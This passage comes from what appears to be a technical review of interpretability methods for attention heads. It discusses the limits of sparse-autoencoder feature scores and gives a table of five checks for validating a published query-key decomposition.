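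The score of 0.585 for entities is more worrying, because entities are real parts of the address. The researchers didn't build query-key pairs from these features, but such pairs could reproduce the attention scores closely while mixing up different entities. *Investigating Relational Composition* describes the findings as a small example of the dark-matter concern, not a full case of it. F1 scores may also miss some of what a dictionary has learned. In another toy model, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* found features whose strength indicates the order of two inputs. A test that checks only whether a feature is active would miss that information.

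### Checks for a published decomposition

The table below lists five checks for judging a list of pairs. A one-sided intervention changes a feature in only the query or only the key. To test agreement across training runs, one can train two dictionaries on the same model or train the model itself twice. Only the second test is informative for singular vectors, because decomposing the same matrix normally gives the same result.

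| Check | Failure it can reveal | Have published methods passed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained score | The list leaves out terms that decide where the head attends | Partly. Kamath and colleagues calculate the error terms for individual prompts, and these sometimes hide the mechanism. Lee and colleagues show the remainder for one sentence. |
| Held-out text | The list works only on the kind of text it came from | Partly. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* tests its rules on separate examples from the same source, but they predict a head's output, not its scores. The order subspace of Lee and colleagues works for objects they hadn't used to find it. |
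| Random rotation or random subspace | Arbitrary directions would do just as well | Yes for singular vectors in Pythia-160M, where rotation removed the sparsity, and for contrastive covariance. The masked dictionaries for GPT-2 small had no such control. |
| One-sided intervention | The features accompany attention without causing it | Yes on selected prompts, for Kamath and colleagues on both sides and Lee and colleagues on the key side. ACC++ removes signals from one side until attention falls, but this is how Franco and colleagues select the signals, so it isn't an independent test. The masked pairs had no such test. |
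| Agreement across training runs | The list depends on the random starting point | Only in a toy model, where Franco and colleagues found the same alignment with different random seeds. For the masked dictionaries, the number of live features was stable, but that doesn't tell us whether they were the same features. |
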